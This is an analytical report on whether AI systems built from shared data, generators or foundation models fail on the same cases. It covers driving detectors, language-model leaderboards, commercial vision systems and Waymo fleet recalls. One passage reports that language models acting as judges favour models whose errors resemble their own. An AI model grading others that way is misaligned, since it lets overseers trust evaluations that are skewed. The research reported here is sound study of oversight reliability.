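### How far a generator resembles a specification

A specification gives every programming team the same description of what the world contains and how the program should respond. A generator plays a similar role for driving companies, because its clips determine how a cyclist in the rain appears to every detector trained on them. The software experiments are therefore relevant, but they measured a different problem from the one in the opening example.

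The specification was mostly sound in both experiments. Knight and Leveson had corrected theirs after an earlier study, and they did not think that any of the common faults came from its wording. The joint failures arose because many builders made mistakes on the same hard parts of the specification. Similarly, two road detectors might both miss a dark figure in heavy rain, whatever footage they were trained on. A generator that produces the cyclist without wheels is more like a specification that contains a wrong formula.

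Neither experiment could have detected an error of that kind. The reference program followed the same requirements as the programs under test, so if the requirements had given a wrong formula, every program would have agreed with the reference and the researchers would have counted no failures. A company has the same problem when it tests a detector on clips from the generator that produced its training data. Shape of Code says that people often suggest a shared specification as a cause of shared mistakes, but that no published study is known to have tested the idea.

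The builders also use the two sources differently. Knight and Leveson's students could email questions about the requirements, and when a question exposed a general flaw, everyone received the correction. A training algorithm fits whatever the clips contain, without any such check. But a driving company has real footage that contradicts the generator wherever the generator is wrong, while the students had little beyond the requirements and 15 worked examples. It is hard to say which difference matters more, but it probably depends on how much real footage a company has of the situation in question.

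In an older study, John Kelly and Algirdas Avizienis had programmers work from three specifications, each in a different notation. Knight and Leveson objected that one person had written all three, so the specifications differed in form but not in origin. Cosmos 3 uses an encoder from an Alibaba generator, so a developer who avoids Cosmos 3 by choosing that generator gets similarly superficial variety, at least for whatever detail the encoder loses.

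### Sharing data and sharing a foundation model

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, brought the question to machine learning. Their component-sharing hypothesis holds that if decision-makers build their systems from the same parts, such as training data or a pretrained model, the systems will tend to fail the same people. To test it they compared how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen by chance:

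$$H = \frac{P(\text{all systems fail the same person})}{P(\text{system 1 fails}) \times \cdots \times P(\text{system } k \text{ fails})}$$

An $H$ of 1 means the failures overlap as much as independent ones would. If two systems each fail 10% of people and both fail the same 3%, $H$ is 3.

To study shared data, Bommasani and colleagues used records about individuals, including 1,000 German credit contracts and a US census survey of 3.6 million people. Each model predicted something different about the same person, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. The models were trained either all on the same sample of people or each on its own sample from the same population. They tried four kinds of model, from logistic regression to small neural networks, and averaged each result over 25 runs.

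Models that shared a sample generally had more overlapping failures, though in some cases models with separate samples had as much overlap or more. Error rates were almost identical in the two settings, so a developer who looked only at accuracy could not have told the settings apart.

The first setting corresponds closely to companies downloading the same finished dataset of clips, and the second to companies each sampling their own clips from the same generator. The experiment suggests that sampling separately should help a little, but the difference between the settings disappeared as the samples grew, as one would expect when both samples come from the same population. Two companies that each generate hundreds of thousands of clips may therefore gain little from generating them separately. The experiment did not test models that learned from different populations, which would correspond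 to using different generators.

Sharing a foundation model gave a different result. The task was to tell from photographs of celebrities whether a person was wearing earrings and, separately, whether they were wearing a necklace. The team trained some models from random starting values, using only the celebrity photographs. For others, it started from CLIP, a model already trained on a much larger collection of web images and captions, and adjusted all its parameters. For a third group, it kept CLIP fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top.

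Models built without CLIP overlapped the most, although the hypothesis predicts that they would overlap the least. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that models trained only on the celebrity photographs all picked up the quirks of that dataset, while CLIP's broader training kept the others from doing so. On this explanation, all three groups shared data, and those built on CLIP also had information from outside it. Models with a fixed CLIP overlapped more than models with an adjusted CLIP, as the hypothesis predicts.

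A test on text gave partial support. The researchers adapted RoBERTa, a language model, to four classification tasks. The models that left RoBERTa unchanged again overlapped most, but a method that changed only 0.08% of the parameters produced about as much overlap as one that changed all of them. Counting shared parameters is therefore a poor way to measure how much two systems share. The test included no models built without RoBERTa, so it cannot show whether sharing a foundation model is worse than not sharing one.

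Bommasani and colleagues caution that the data experiments used small tables and simple models, while the others used images, text and large networks, which may explain part of the difference. Cohen and colleagues cite the work as support for the component-sharing hypothesis. That is a fair reading of the training-data results, but the photograph results suggest the opposite.

The photograph results suggest that clips from a shared generator could make failures overlap less among small companies that depend on the same limited public dataset, provided the generator adds situations the dataset lacks. A company with its own large archive has less to gain, because its data already differs from its competitors'.

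### Correlated errors without a comparison group

The insurers Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler have an interest in whether many customers' AI systems could fail at once. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, their researchers Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) examined three ways systems can be related.

Li and colleagues trained several kinds of model on the same 16,512 records of Californian house prices and tested them on another 4,128. Every pair of models had positively correlated errors, and the correlations among three of them were above 0.7. Among image classifiers trained on 2,000 small photographs, models of the same type made similar errors. Two convolutional networks, which scan an image in small patches, agreed strongly with each other but only weakly with the other classifiers. Correlation was more widespread among eight language models adapted to classify financial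 news than among the image classifiers, which Li and colleagues attribute to the language models' shared transformer design.

In the second case, eight models used the same algorithm and dataset, but each lacked a different piece of information about the houses. Their errors were all moderately or strongly correlated. The correlations were strongest among models that lacked something unimportant and still had the location and local income.

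The third case is closest to shared weights. Li and colleagues adapted each of eight pretrained image models to four tasks, from recognising handwritten digits to classifying satellite photographs. They did the same with eight language models and four sets of texts. A base model that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. VGG models, for instance, made fewer errors than ResNet models on every image task. The language models followed the same pattern on three of their tasks, but their results varied more on sorting news by topic.

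This last result shows that the choice of base model affects quality across many tasks, but not that two products built on VGG would fail on the same image. The correlation is between average error rates on different datasets, and each coefficient is calculated from only eight base models.

The first two cases compare errors on the same inputs, but they include no models trained on different data. A house with an unusual price will mislead any model, so some correlation would remain even if nothing were shared. Li and colleagues' correlations combine the effect of the common dataset with the difficulty of the cases, and the experiment does not separate the two.

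*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) measured how much the errors of two image models differ by counting how often exactly one of them was right. This happened least often when the models differed only in their random starting values, more often as their training methods became more different, and most often when they had trained on different datasets. This fits the idea that training data matters more than small differences in training method, which would make the choice of generator important. But the study used ordinary images, and training on different datasets of these is not the same as training on data from different generators.

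### Studies that come close

A direct test would be to train several perception or robot models on one generator's data and several others on different generators' data, then compare which real cases each model fails on. Four differently worded searches of a large preprint archive found no study that does this. One may still exist, because the searches did not cover other sources or look separately for work on robot policies. Several studies include part of this design. Odunlami and colleagues came closest, using four generators and many network designs, but they compared only overall error rates.

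Two studies varied the generator used for training data and found that the choice matters. Their models learn to tell generated images from real ones, so they have to learn the generator's peculiarities. In *Generalized Synthetic Image Detection with Enhanced RGB-Noise Representation Learning* (2026), a model trained on images from a single older generator was nearly perfect on images from other generators of the same type, but its score fell to 86.74% on images from DALL-E 2, which works differently. After training on images from many sources, it scored above 99% on generators like DALL-E 2. In *Combating Pattern and Content Bias* (2026), models trained on pairs drawn from seven generators did better than models trained on one. Both studies suggest that a generator leaves a recognisable mark on its images and that a model can come to depend on it. A car detector doesn't need to recognise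 such marks, so the effect on it should be weaker.

Another line of work depends on the mark surviving training. *Training Data Provenance Verification* (2025) proposes a test of whether a model was trained on images from a particular generator, based on comparing the model's performance on different kinds of images. If such tests worked on driving models, an investigator could find out which companies share a generator without relying on announcements.

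*WorldFailBench* (2026) found that a shared world model misrepresented the failures of several robot policies in the same way, though the policies were tested in the model rather than trained on its data. It compared where the policies failed in reference runs with where they appeared to fail in videos generated by world models. In a task of arranging blocks by size, 66% of one policy's failures in the reference runs happened while grasping the small block and 16% while placing a block. In videos from a world model called DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. All five policies showed the same shift from grasping to placing. If five companies tested their robots in DreamDojo, all five might focus on placing blocks while their robots kept failing to grasp them.

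The benchmark's other results suggest that this weakness is general. Of the seven world models, the one whose success rates best matched the reference had a correlation of 0.597. Its agreement with the reference on the stage at which policies failed was only 0.052, and no model scored above 0.095 on this measure.

### Designing the missing experiment

An experiment to settle the matter would compare four groups of detectors, all trained on the same amount of real footage for the same number of steps. The first group would train on real footage only. The second would add clips from one shared generator. In the third, each detector would add clips from a different generator. The fourth would also use different generators, but ones that share a component, such as the encoder common to Cosmos 3 and Wan2.2-TI2V-5B. Every group would contain the same set of detector designs, because Li and colleagues'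 results suggest that similar designs err in similar ways. Each detector would also have its own real recordings, as each company does.

Researchers would then test all the detectors on the same set of real images showing rare conditions, such as cyclists in capes, snow over lane markings, and animals on unlit roads. Nobody would be allowed to use these images to train a detector or adapt a generator. The images would have to be real because a generated test set could contain the flaw under investigation.

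Suppose the test set has 1,000 images and each of two detectors misses the road user in 10% of them. If their failures were independent, both would miss in

$$1{,}000 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 10$$

images. Chance would move this number by about 3 in either direction (one standard deviation), so 40 joint misses would be clear evidence that the failures are not independent. They would not be evidence against the generator, because some images are hard for every detector.

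The real-only group measures that difficulty. The numbers below are invented to show how the groups would separate the causes:

| Detectors train on | Images both miss, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Real footage only | 30 |
| Real footage and different generators | 30 |
| Real footage and different generators with the same encoder | 32 |
| Real footage and one shared generator | 40 |

Of the 40 joint misses with a shared generator, 10 would be expected if the detectors failed independently, 20 more come from the difficulty of the images, and the last 10 come from sharing the generator. If the real-only detectors had also missed 40 together, sharing the generator would have added no joint misses. If the detectors with different generators had missed 38 together, most of those last 10 would come from mistakes that generators have in common, perhaps because they all learned from web video with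 few caped cyclists, and having companies use different generators would prevent few joint misses.

A thousand images would be enough to reject independence but not to measure the generator's contribution. Chance alone would shift counts of 30 and 40 by 5 or 6 each, so a gap of 10 could easily be luck. With 10,000 images, the counts would be 300 and 400, and the gap of 100 would be nearly four times its standard error. Testing every group on the same images makes the comparison somewhat more precise. But real images of rare conditions are scarce, which is why developers use a generator.

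Planting a known flaw would need far fewer images. An experimenter could fine-tune a generator until it always draws caped cyclists without wheels, train some of the detectors on its clips, and test all of them on 300 real photographs of caped cyclists. If the flawed clips raised each detector's misses from 90 to 180, the effect would be clear without a statistical test. Repeating this with different proportions of synthetic data would show how much real footage it takes to correct the error. The experiment would measure how a flaw spreads, but not how often generators have such flaws.

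The experimenter would also have to report both the number of joint misses and Bommasani and colleagues' ratio for each group, because generated clips can make detectors both more accurate and more alike. Suppose that in the real-only group each detector misses 10% of the 1,000 images and two detectors both miss 30 of them, as in the table. With a shared generator, each might miss only 8%, and both might miss 28. The ratio would rise from 3 to about 4.4, since we would now expect 6.4 joint misses if the failures were independent, but fewer cyclists would go unseen by both. The ratio describes how much the failures overlap, but the safety of a cyclist who relies on a second system after the first has missed her depends on the number of joint misses.

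A hit-or-miss score is too coarse for images with several road users. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) instead calculates the proportion of errors in each image that all the detectors share, averages it over the test set, and subtracts the average from 1. A higher score means that the detectors' errors overlap less.

The design needs a change for robots because policies trained without generated videos fail too often at new behaviours. In *DreamGen*, such a policy succeeded on only 11.2% of them. Two policies with that success rate would fail together in about 79% of attempts even if their failures were independent, which leaves little room to detect additional joint failures. Giving every policy a few real demonstrations of each new behaviour would lower the failure rate enough to compare the groups.

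## Measured overlap of errors among AI systems already in use

Many companies' models have answered the same test questions, so anyone with their answers can count how often two models get the same question wrong, without running a controlled experiment. Researchers who do this don't control what the models have in common and often don't know what it is. The errors may overlap because of shared training data, a shared design, or questions that any system would get wrong.

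### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure of similarity is how often two systems are either both right or both wrong. This measure is misleading for accurate systems, because they agree most of the time even if their failures are independent. For example, if two detectors each judge 90% of 1,000 images correctly and fail independently, both are right on about 810 images and both are wrong on about 10, so they agree on about 82%. Two detectors that fail independently and are each right half the time would agree on only about 50%.

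Error consistency, a measure that Geirhos and colleagues introduced in 2020 to compare image classifiers with people, corrects for this:

$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement expected from the two accuracies alone. Independent systems score about 0, and systems that always succeed and fail together score 1. Suppose the two accurate detectors miss the same 30 images, and the two weak ones miss the same 350.

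| | Accurate pair | Weak pair |
|---|---|---|
| Images each detector misses | 100 | 500 |
| Images both miss | 30 | 350 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 10 | 250 |
| Raw agreement | 86% | 70% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Error consistency | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Joint misses divided by the number expected | 3 | 1.4 |

The accurate pair looks more alike than the other pair by raw agreement, but less alike by error consistency. The ratio in the last row, which Bommasani and colleagues used, makes the accurate pair look more alike again. Both corrected figures are sound. The ratio measures how wrong an engineer would be to assume independence, while error consistency measures how close the two detectors are to being interchangeable. Which pair of systems overlaps more can therefore depend on the measure.

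Two models can give different wrong answers to a multiple-choice question, so researchers can count how often they chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. With four options, models that picked among the three wrong answers at random would match a third of the time. The rate of matching wrong answers doesn't show how often both models are wrong, and it is of little use for a detector that either finds a cyclist or doesn't.

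*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) combines the two ideas in a metric called CAPA. It has the same form as error consistency but counts different wrong answers as disagreement. It also uses the probability each model gives to each option, so two models that split 51 to 49 and 49 to 51 count as nearly alike even though their top answers differ. CAPA equals error consistency on yes-or-no tasks where only the chosen answers are available.

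### Language models from different developers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 349 language models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had guessed at random among the wrong options. On HELM, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, the figure was 60%, compared with 33% for random guessing.

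Models from the same developer agreed about 7 percentage points more often on the Hugging Face questions and 2 points more often on HELM. Models with the same base architecture agreed about 8 points more often on the Hugging Face questions. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two models of average accuracy.

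Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer stood out on HELM by giving the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models, and the answers alone aren't enough to identify the link, if there is one. But an investigator who could run several companies' driving software on the same footage might detect an undisclosed common source in a similar way.

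Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same band. CAPA rose with accuracy, so more accurate models made more similar mistakes even after the correction for chance. The researchers do not know why. The trend was stronger among models trained further to follow instructions.

Overlapping errors also make models less reliable at checking each other. Goel and colleagues asked nine language models to mark written answers without an answer key. One from Alibaba's Qwen family judged a smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model from Meta 67% correct. In the multiple-choice version, however, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model 41%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after a correction for accuracy. Cosmos 3 was developed from Qwen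 weights, so a Qwen model that screens its clips might be similarly lenient, although these tests involved only text.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If the firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none, and if all the firms used one model, 75% would get none. Using different models therefore gave much, but not all, of the protection that independent rankings would give. Some of the excluded applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the 20% is not an error rate.

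### Forecasts by three companies' models

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reported even stronger overlap in forecasting. It tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all with known outcomes. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors had a correlation of 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, and 0.75 and 0.74 for the other two pairs. Removing 154 questions whose answers the models might have seen in training left the average correlation almost unchanged.

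These correlations look more alarming than they are, because the same outcome enters both models' errors. Suppose 30% of events happen, and two forecasters know nothing about any of them. Each names 30% plus a random amount of their own, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their forecasts are unrelated, but their errors have a correlation of

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.2^2} = \frac{0.21}{0.25} = 0.84$$

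The average correlation of 0.77 across the three pairs of models does not prove that they make the same mistakes. Spiro compares it with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions. All three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 points on average, which is better evidence of a shared flaw.

Spiro then tested whether people had absorbed the models' errors. On 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the Metaculus community's forecasts moved somewhat towards what the models would later predict, with a correlation of 0.20. After he allowed for the community's movement towards the true outcome, the models' remaining influence was indistinguishable from zero. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed, so this is weak evidence that the models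 had no influence. The community was also more accurate than any of the models, so its members had little reason to defer to them.

Before ChatGPT, the community had overestimated roughly the same topics as the models, with a correlation of 0.87 across five topics. Spiro suggests that the models learned these biases from human writing, though five topics are too few to be sure. If he is right, systems can share a bias because they learned from the same world rather than because one influenced the other.

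### Commercial systems that fail the same people

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) studies systems that companies were selling between 2020 and 2022. Some of them work from images, which makes them a closer comparison for cars than language models answering exam questions. The study uses an existing audit that ran three companies' systems on each of 11 datasets. The audit tested systems from Google, Microsoft and Face++ on recognising emotions in faces, and other sets of three on recognising spoken commands and classifying the sentiment of written reviews.

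The last column of this table is the product of the three systems' failure rates.

| Test | Most accurate system fails | All three fail | All three, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions in faces (RAF-DB) | 28.3% | 15.2% | 3.8% |
| Emotions in faces (FER+) | 15.6% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| Spoken commands (FLUENT) | 1.9% | 1.0% | 0.004% |
| Shopping reviews (SHOP) | 7.8% | 3.9% | 0.09% |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 13.6% | 4.3% | 1.4% |

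In nine of the 11 tests, both of the other systems also failed in between 42% and 67% of the cases where the most accurate system failed. A customer would therefore often gain nothing by switching to another product when the best one fails.

Product updates did little to help customers whom every system had failed. When a company's system improved from one year to the next, cases that both competitors also got wrong made up 27% of its earlier errors but only 10% of the errors it fixed. Amazon's review classifier, for example, fixed 78 reviews that all three systems had got wrong but began misclassifying 78 others, which became joint failures. Hard cases are naturally the last to improve, but a company that judges a new generator or detector by its average score could see steady progress while the shared failures stay much the same.

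### Hard cases or shared mistakes

Toups and colleagues tested whether the systems failed together only because some cases were hard. In one set of face photographs, ten people had labelled each picture. The systems failed together more often on pictures the labellers disagreed on, but joint failures were still more common than expected by chance on pictures that all ten labelled the same way. Disagreement among labellers therefore explains only part of the overlap.

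They ran a similar test on 656 photographs of skin lesions, which two published models and two dermatologists had classified as malignant or benign. The models failed together more often than chance predicts on photographs that both dermatologists got wrong, and as often as chance predicts on those that both got right. The dermatologists' errors overlapped even more than the models' did.

The models' joint failures varied with skin colour, which complicates this account. Their joint failure rate was 8.2 percentage points above chance on the darkest skin and 1.5 points below chance on the lightest. The overlap in dermatologists' errors did not vary significantly with skin colour. A shortage of dark skin in both models' training images would produce this pattern, but Toups and colleagues did not test that explanation. A shortage of caped cyclists in driving data might have a similar effect.

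They also calculated that, for uneven difficulty to explain the joint failures in the audit, about a quarter of the cases would have to be roughly 3.5 times as hard as average for every system. They consider that much variation extreme, but it seems modest for driving. In the example based on Eckhardt and Lee's model, a system was 50,000 times as likely to fail in the rare hard situation as elsewhere.

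Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, re-examined the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. Their method comes from educational testing and estimates an ability $\theta_j$ for each model $j$ along with two properties of each question $i$:

$$P(\text{model } j \text{ answers } i \text{ correctly}) = \Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

The number $d_i$ sets how easy the question is, $a_i$ sets how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones, and $\Phi$ converts the result into a probability. Jo and colleagues treated each answer option as a separate item, which also accounts for wrong answers that all models tend to choose. They then checked whether models still erred together more often than these probabilities predict. The excess overlap shrank greatly, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

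Goel and colleagues found that difficulty was only a minor factor, which seems to conflict with this result, but they tested something different. They checked whether models were more alike on harder questions, to see if that could explain why overlap rises with accuracy. Jo and colleagues asked how much overlap remains after accounting for each question's difficulty.

Jo and colleagues' correction for question difficulty can also hide real overlap. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, which probably share designs and training data, the models seemed unrelated. The overlap appeared only when they added other companies' models. If every model in a group fails on the same questions, the method attributes those failures to difficulty and finds no further overlap. Jo and colleagues prove that, for any pattern of joint errors, some set of hidden question properties makes the models look independent.

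Jo and colleagues got a clearer result from the Hugging Face leaderboard than from HELM because the leaderboard's models are more varied. Those models formed two clusters, which corresponded more closely to who built them and with what methods than to subject or accuracy. Jo and colleagues therefore conclude that some of the overlap there comes from shared origins, but they could not tell whether the same is true for HELM.

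The same ambiguity would affect road tests. If every company trained on Cosmos clips and every detector missed cyclists in capes, this method would attribute the misses to the difficulty of detecting such cyclists, unless the comparison included detectors trained without Cosmos.

### Detectors for driving

Car developers have a strong reason to hope that perception subsystems fail independently, because they would then need far less testing. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) considers a target of at most one fatal accident caused by perception errors per 5 billion kilometres, a twentieth of its estimated rate for human drivers in Germany. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 15 billion kilometres of driving without a fatal accident. If two independent subsystems can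 each detect road users alone, an accident requires both to fail in the same kilometre. Each may then fail once in about 70,000 kilometres, and showing that takes only about 520,000 kilometres of testing in total.

Gottschalk and colleagues trained image classifiers with increasingly different data, designs and starting weights. Even the most different networks had errors with a correlation close to 0.60. If failures on the road were correlated to that degree, one subsystem would fail in about 60% of the cases where the other did. Each subsystem could then fail no more than about once in 3 billion kilometres, and the saving in test distance would disappear.

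Training the networks to err differently reduced the average correlation to zero but made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different views of the same object, as a stand-in for different sensors, reduced the correlation more effectively than the other methods, though not enough to make the errors independent. All the experiments used small academic datasets, such as images of handwritten characters, so there is no good reason to expect the figure of 0.60 to hold for rare failures on real roads.

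*Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* scores object detectors on street scenes in two ways, by the errors they share and by the objects they all get right. Suppose an image contains a person, a bike and a dog. Two detectors both find the person, only one finds the bike, and neither finds the dog. At least one detector is right on two thirds of the objects, and both are right on one third. These two figures limit how reliable any method of combining the detectors can be. The test footage came from a driving simulator, and a single laboratory assembled the detectors and camera positions, so the results don't compare different companies' products.

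Three searches of a preprint archive found no study that compares different makers' detectors image by image on the same road images, though one may exist elsewhere, such as in a testing body's reports. The closest measurement found for separately built commercial vision systems is the one on faces, where joint failures were about four to six times as common as they would be if the systems failed independently. Those systems failed on 16% to 39% of pictures, far more often than would be acceptable for a detector used on the road. The companies also disclosed too little for Toups and colleagues to test whether shared training data was a cause.

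The language-model figures probably overstate how much error overlap shared data causes among driving systems. Language-model developers train on much of the same public text, while driving companies record footage with their own cameras. Driving systems could still fail in many of the same situations simply because those situations are hard, and none of these studies compares systems trained on the same generator's output with systems that were not.

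## Recalls, road tests and outages that affected many vehicles at once

Common-mode failures already happen on public roads. A fault in a robotaxi company's driving software is usually present in every car in its fleet, because they all run the same program. Fleet recalls are therefore good evidence of how a shared fault behaves in traffic, but they show little about how a fault could pass from one company to another. Tests of different makes of car are more useful for that, as are defects in parts that several manufacturers bought from one supplier.

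### Software recalls that covered a whole fleet

Waymo owns its robotaxis and updates their software itself. It reports each recall to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, which publishes the report. In February 2024, according to InsideEVs, Waymo recalled 444 robotaxis that had trouble with vehicles being towed. The six recalls in the table, filed in 2025 and 2026, each covered more than a thousand robotaxis.

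| Situation | Vehicles | What revealed the fault | Fix across the fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gates and chains across the road | 1,212 | 16 collisions, from December 2022 | 26 December 2024 |
| Stopped school buses | 3,067 | Waymo's monitoring and media reports, from September 2025 | 17 November 2025 |
| Flooded higher-speed roads | 3,791 | One empty car, 20 April 2026 | Operating limits the same day; final fix pending in May |
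| Freeway construction zones | 3,871 | 13 cars in Phoenix and the Bay Area, April and May 2026 | 29 June 2026 |
| Closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | 11 incidents, October and November 2026 | Freeway driving halted; fix pending in November |
| Police directing traffic by hand | 4,488 | A collision | 6 November 2026 |

The school-bus filing best explains how one change can give a whole fleet a new fault. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could classify itself as obstructing the bus and drive on while the stop arm was still out. The feature had not caused this problem before the release.

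Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and its monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's engineers identified the cause that month, and the company corrected all the cars between 5 and 17 November. The fault lasted about two months and led to 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

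Waymo took much longer to fix the fault with gates and chains. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes seven collisions that the regulator had cited and nine more that Waymo disclosed, none of which injured anyone. Just over two years passed between the earliest collision and the last car's update. Waymo had noticed the weakness and was already working on updates before the regulator began its inquiry in May 2024. It filed the recall in May 2025, more than four months after the fix was complete, so the date of a recall is a poor guide to how long cars drove with the fault.

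The construction-zone recall comes closest to showing a shared blind spot, because several cars made the same mistake within hours. On 19 April 2026, five Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed freeway lanes by driving between the cones. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the software may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards or may have failed to recognise the construction zone. The filing does not give the number of Waymo cars that passed the same sites correctly, so outsiders cannot calculate how strongly one car's error predicted the next car's.

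Some of these faults lay in the cars' driving decisions rather than in what they could see. The car that drove into the flood had detected the water. It slowed but did not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The cars that passed school buses had already stopped or begun to stop for them. More realistic training footage of floods and buses would therefore not obviously have prevented either failure.

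### Faults that returned after the fix

Waymo's cars all run the same software, so the company can correct them all within days. It restricted driving on flood-prone roads on the day of the incident. But if its engineers misjudge the fault, every car gets the same incomplete repair.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into the school-bus recall because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. An update that removed the fault completely should have left almost no incidents. The update may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the count covers almost a year of driving after it, with a growing fleet, and only about two months between the faulty release and the update.

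The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo cars. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five came after Waymo's letter of 5 November 2025 about software updates. Waymo did not finish installing the correction until 17 November, so some of those cars may not have had it yet. The delay cannot explain the incidents of 12 and 14 January 2026 in Austin, which the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining. The cars may have had a second fault that the update did not address.

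Freeway closures also caused trouble again, although Waymo had updated every affected car by 29 June 2026. The company counted eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes one case in which a robotaxi tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove on the shoulder. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways, and Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports no collisions or injuries from these events.

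Waymo also says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, according to Rivers. The claim is compatible with the recalls. Cars spend little time near construction zones, so a fleet can handle these zones badly and still do very well on average.

The recalls also show how withdrawing a whole fleet affects a city. In May 2026 Waymo suspended freeway trips in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami, a day after it stopped all service in Atlanta, San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of extreme weather and flooding. SFist (2026) pointed out that holiday travellers could no longer take a Waymo to San Francisco's airport by freeway. Other companies' cars could still make the trip, but if several companies had inherited the same fault from one generator, the regulator might have had to stop them all, and travellers would have lost those substitutes, as in the ten-company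 example.

### The San Francisco power cut

Cars can also fail together when they all need the same outside help. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected 130,000 customers at its peak, and Fortune (2025) reported that Waymo cars stopped mid-ride across the city. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

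Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may still ask for confirmation before it crosses. On the day of the power cut, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in streets that were already jammed. Waymo paused the service and brought the cars back to their depots in waves. Axios adds that the power cut also disrupted the mobile networks that remote help depends on, so the backlog may not explain every stalled car.

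A small overload can cause long delays. Suppose, with invented figures, that remote staff can answer ten requests a minute. At a steady nine requests a minute, cars hardly wait. At twelve a minute, the backlog grows by two every minute, so a request sent after an hour joins a queue of 120 and takes 12 minutes to reach staff. Each car's behaviour is reasonable on its own, and testing one car at a dark junction would not reveal the problem.

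According to a commentary from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free one car before they could move the next. That is difficult if the company's procedures treat each car as independent.

Waymo responded with a fleet-wide update that gives the cars information about outages so that they can cross intersections more decisively. Fewer requests for human help shorten the queue, but they also give people fewer chances to catch a mistake, and the cars then rely more on the software they all share.

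No world foundation model is known to have contributed to the San Francisco failure. The failure is relevant because several companies' fleets could depend on the same power supply and mobile networks, whatever data they trained on. If two fleets stalled on the same night, an investigator would have to rule out such causes before blaming a common source of training data.

### Blind spots in different makes of car

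In January 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, published night-time tests of automatic braking for pedestrians that showed a weakness in cars from two manufacturers. Its staff drove three 2023 models at 25 miles an hour towards a dummy crossing the road, and varied the street lighting and the dummy's clothes. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of the runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%. The Subaru Forester hit it only once.

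The Honda and the Mazda had particular trouble detecting pedestrians in reflective strips, which road workers and police officers wear so that human drivers can see them more easily. Someone dressed to be seen on a dark road could therefore be at more risk from a car that relies on its own detection.

The Subaru, an ordinary production car, nearly always stopped for the pedestrian at night, so the difficulty of the scene cannot be the whole reason the other two cars failed. Something in their designs must have contributed.

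The overall percentages, however, cannot show whether the Honda and the Mazda failed together more often than chance predicts. If each car faced the same set of conditions, and their failures were independent, both would hit the dummy in

$$0.84 \times 0.88 \approx 74\%$$

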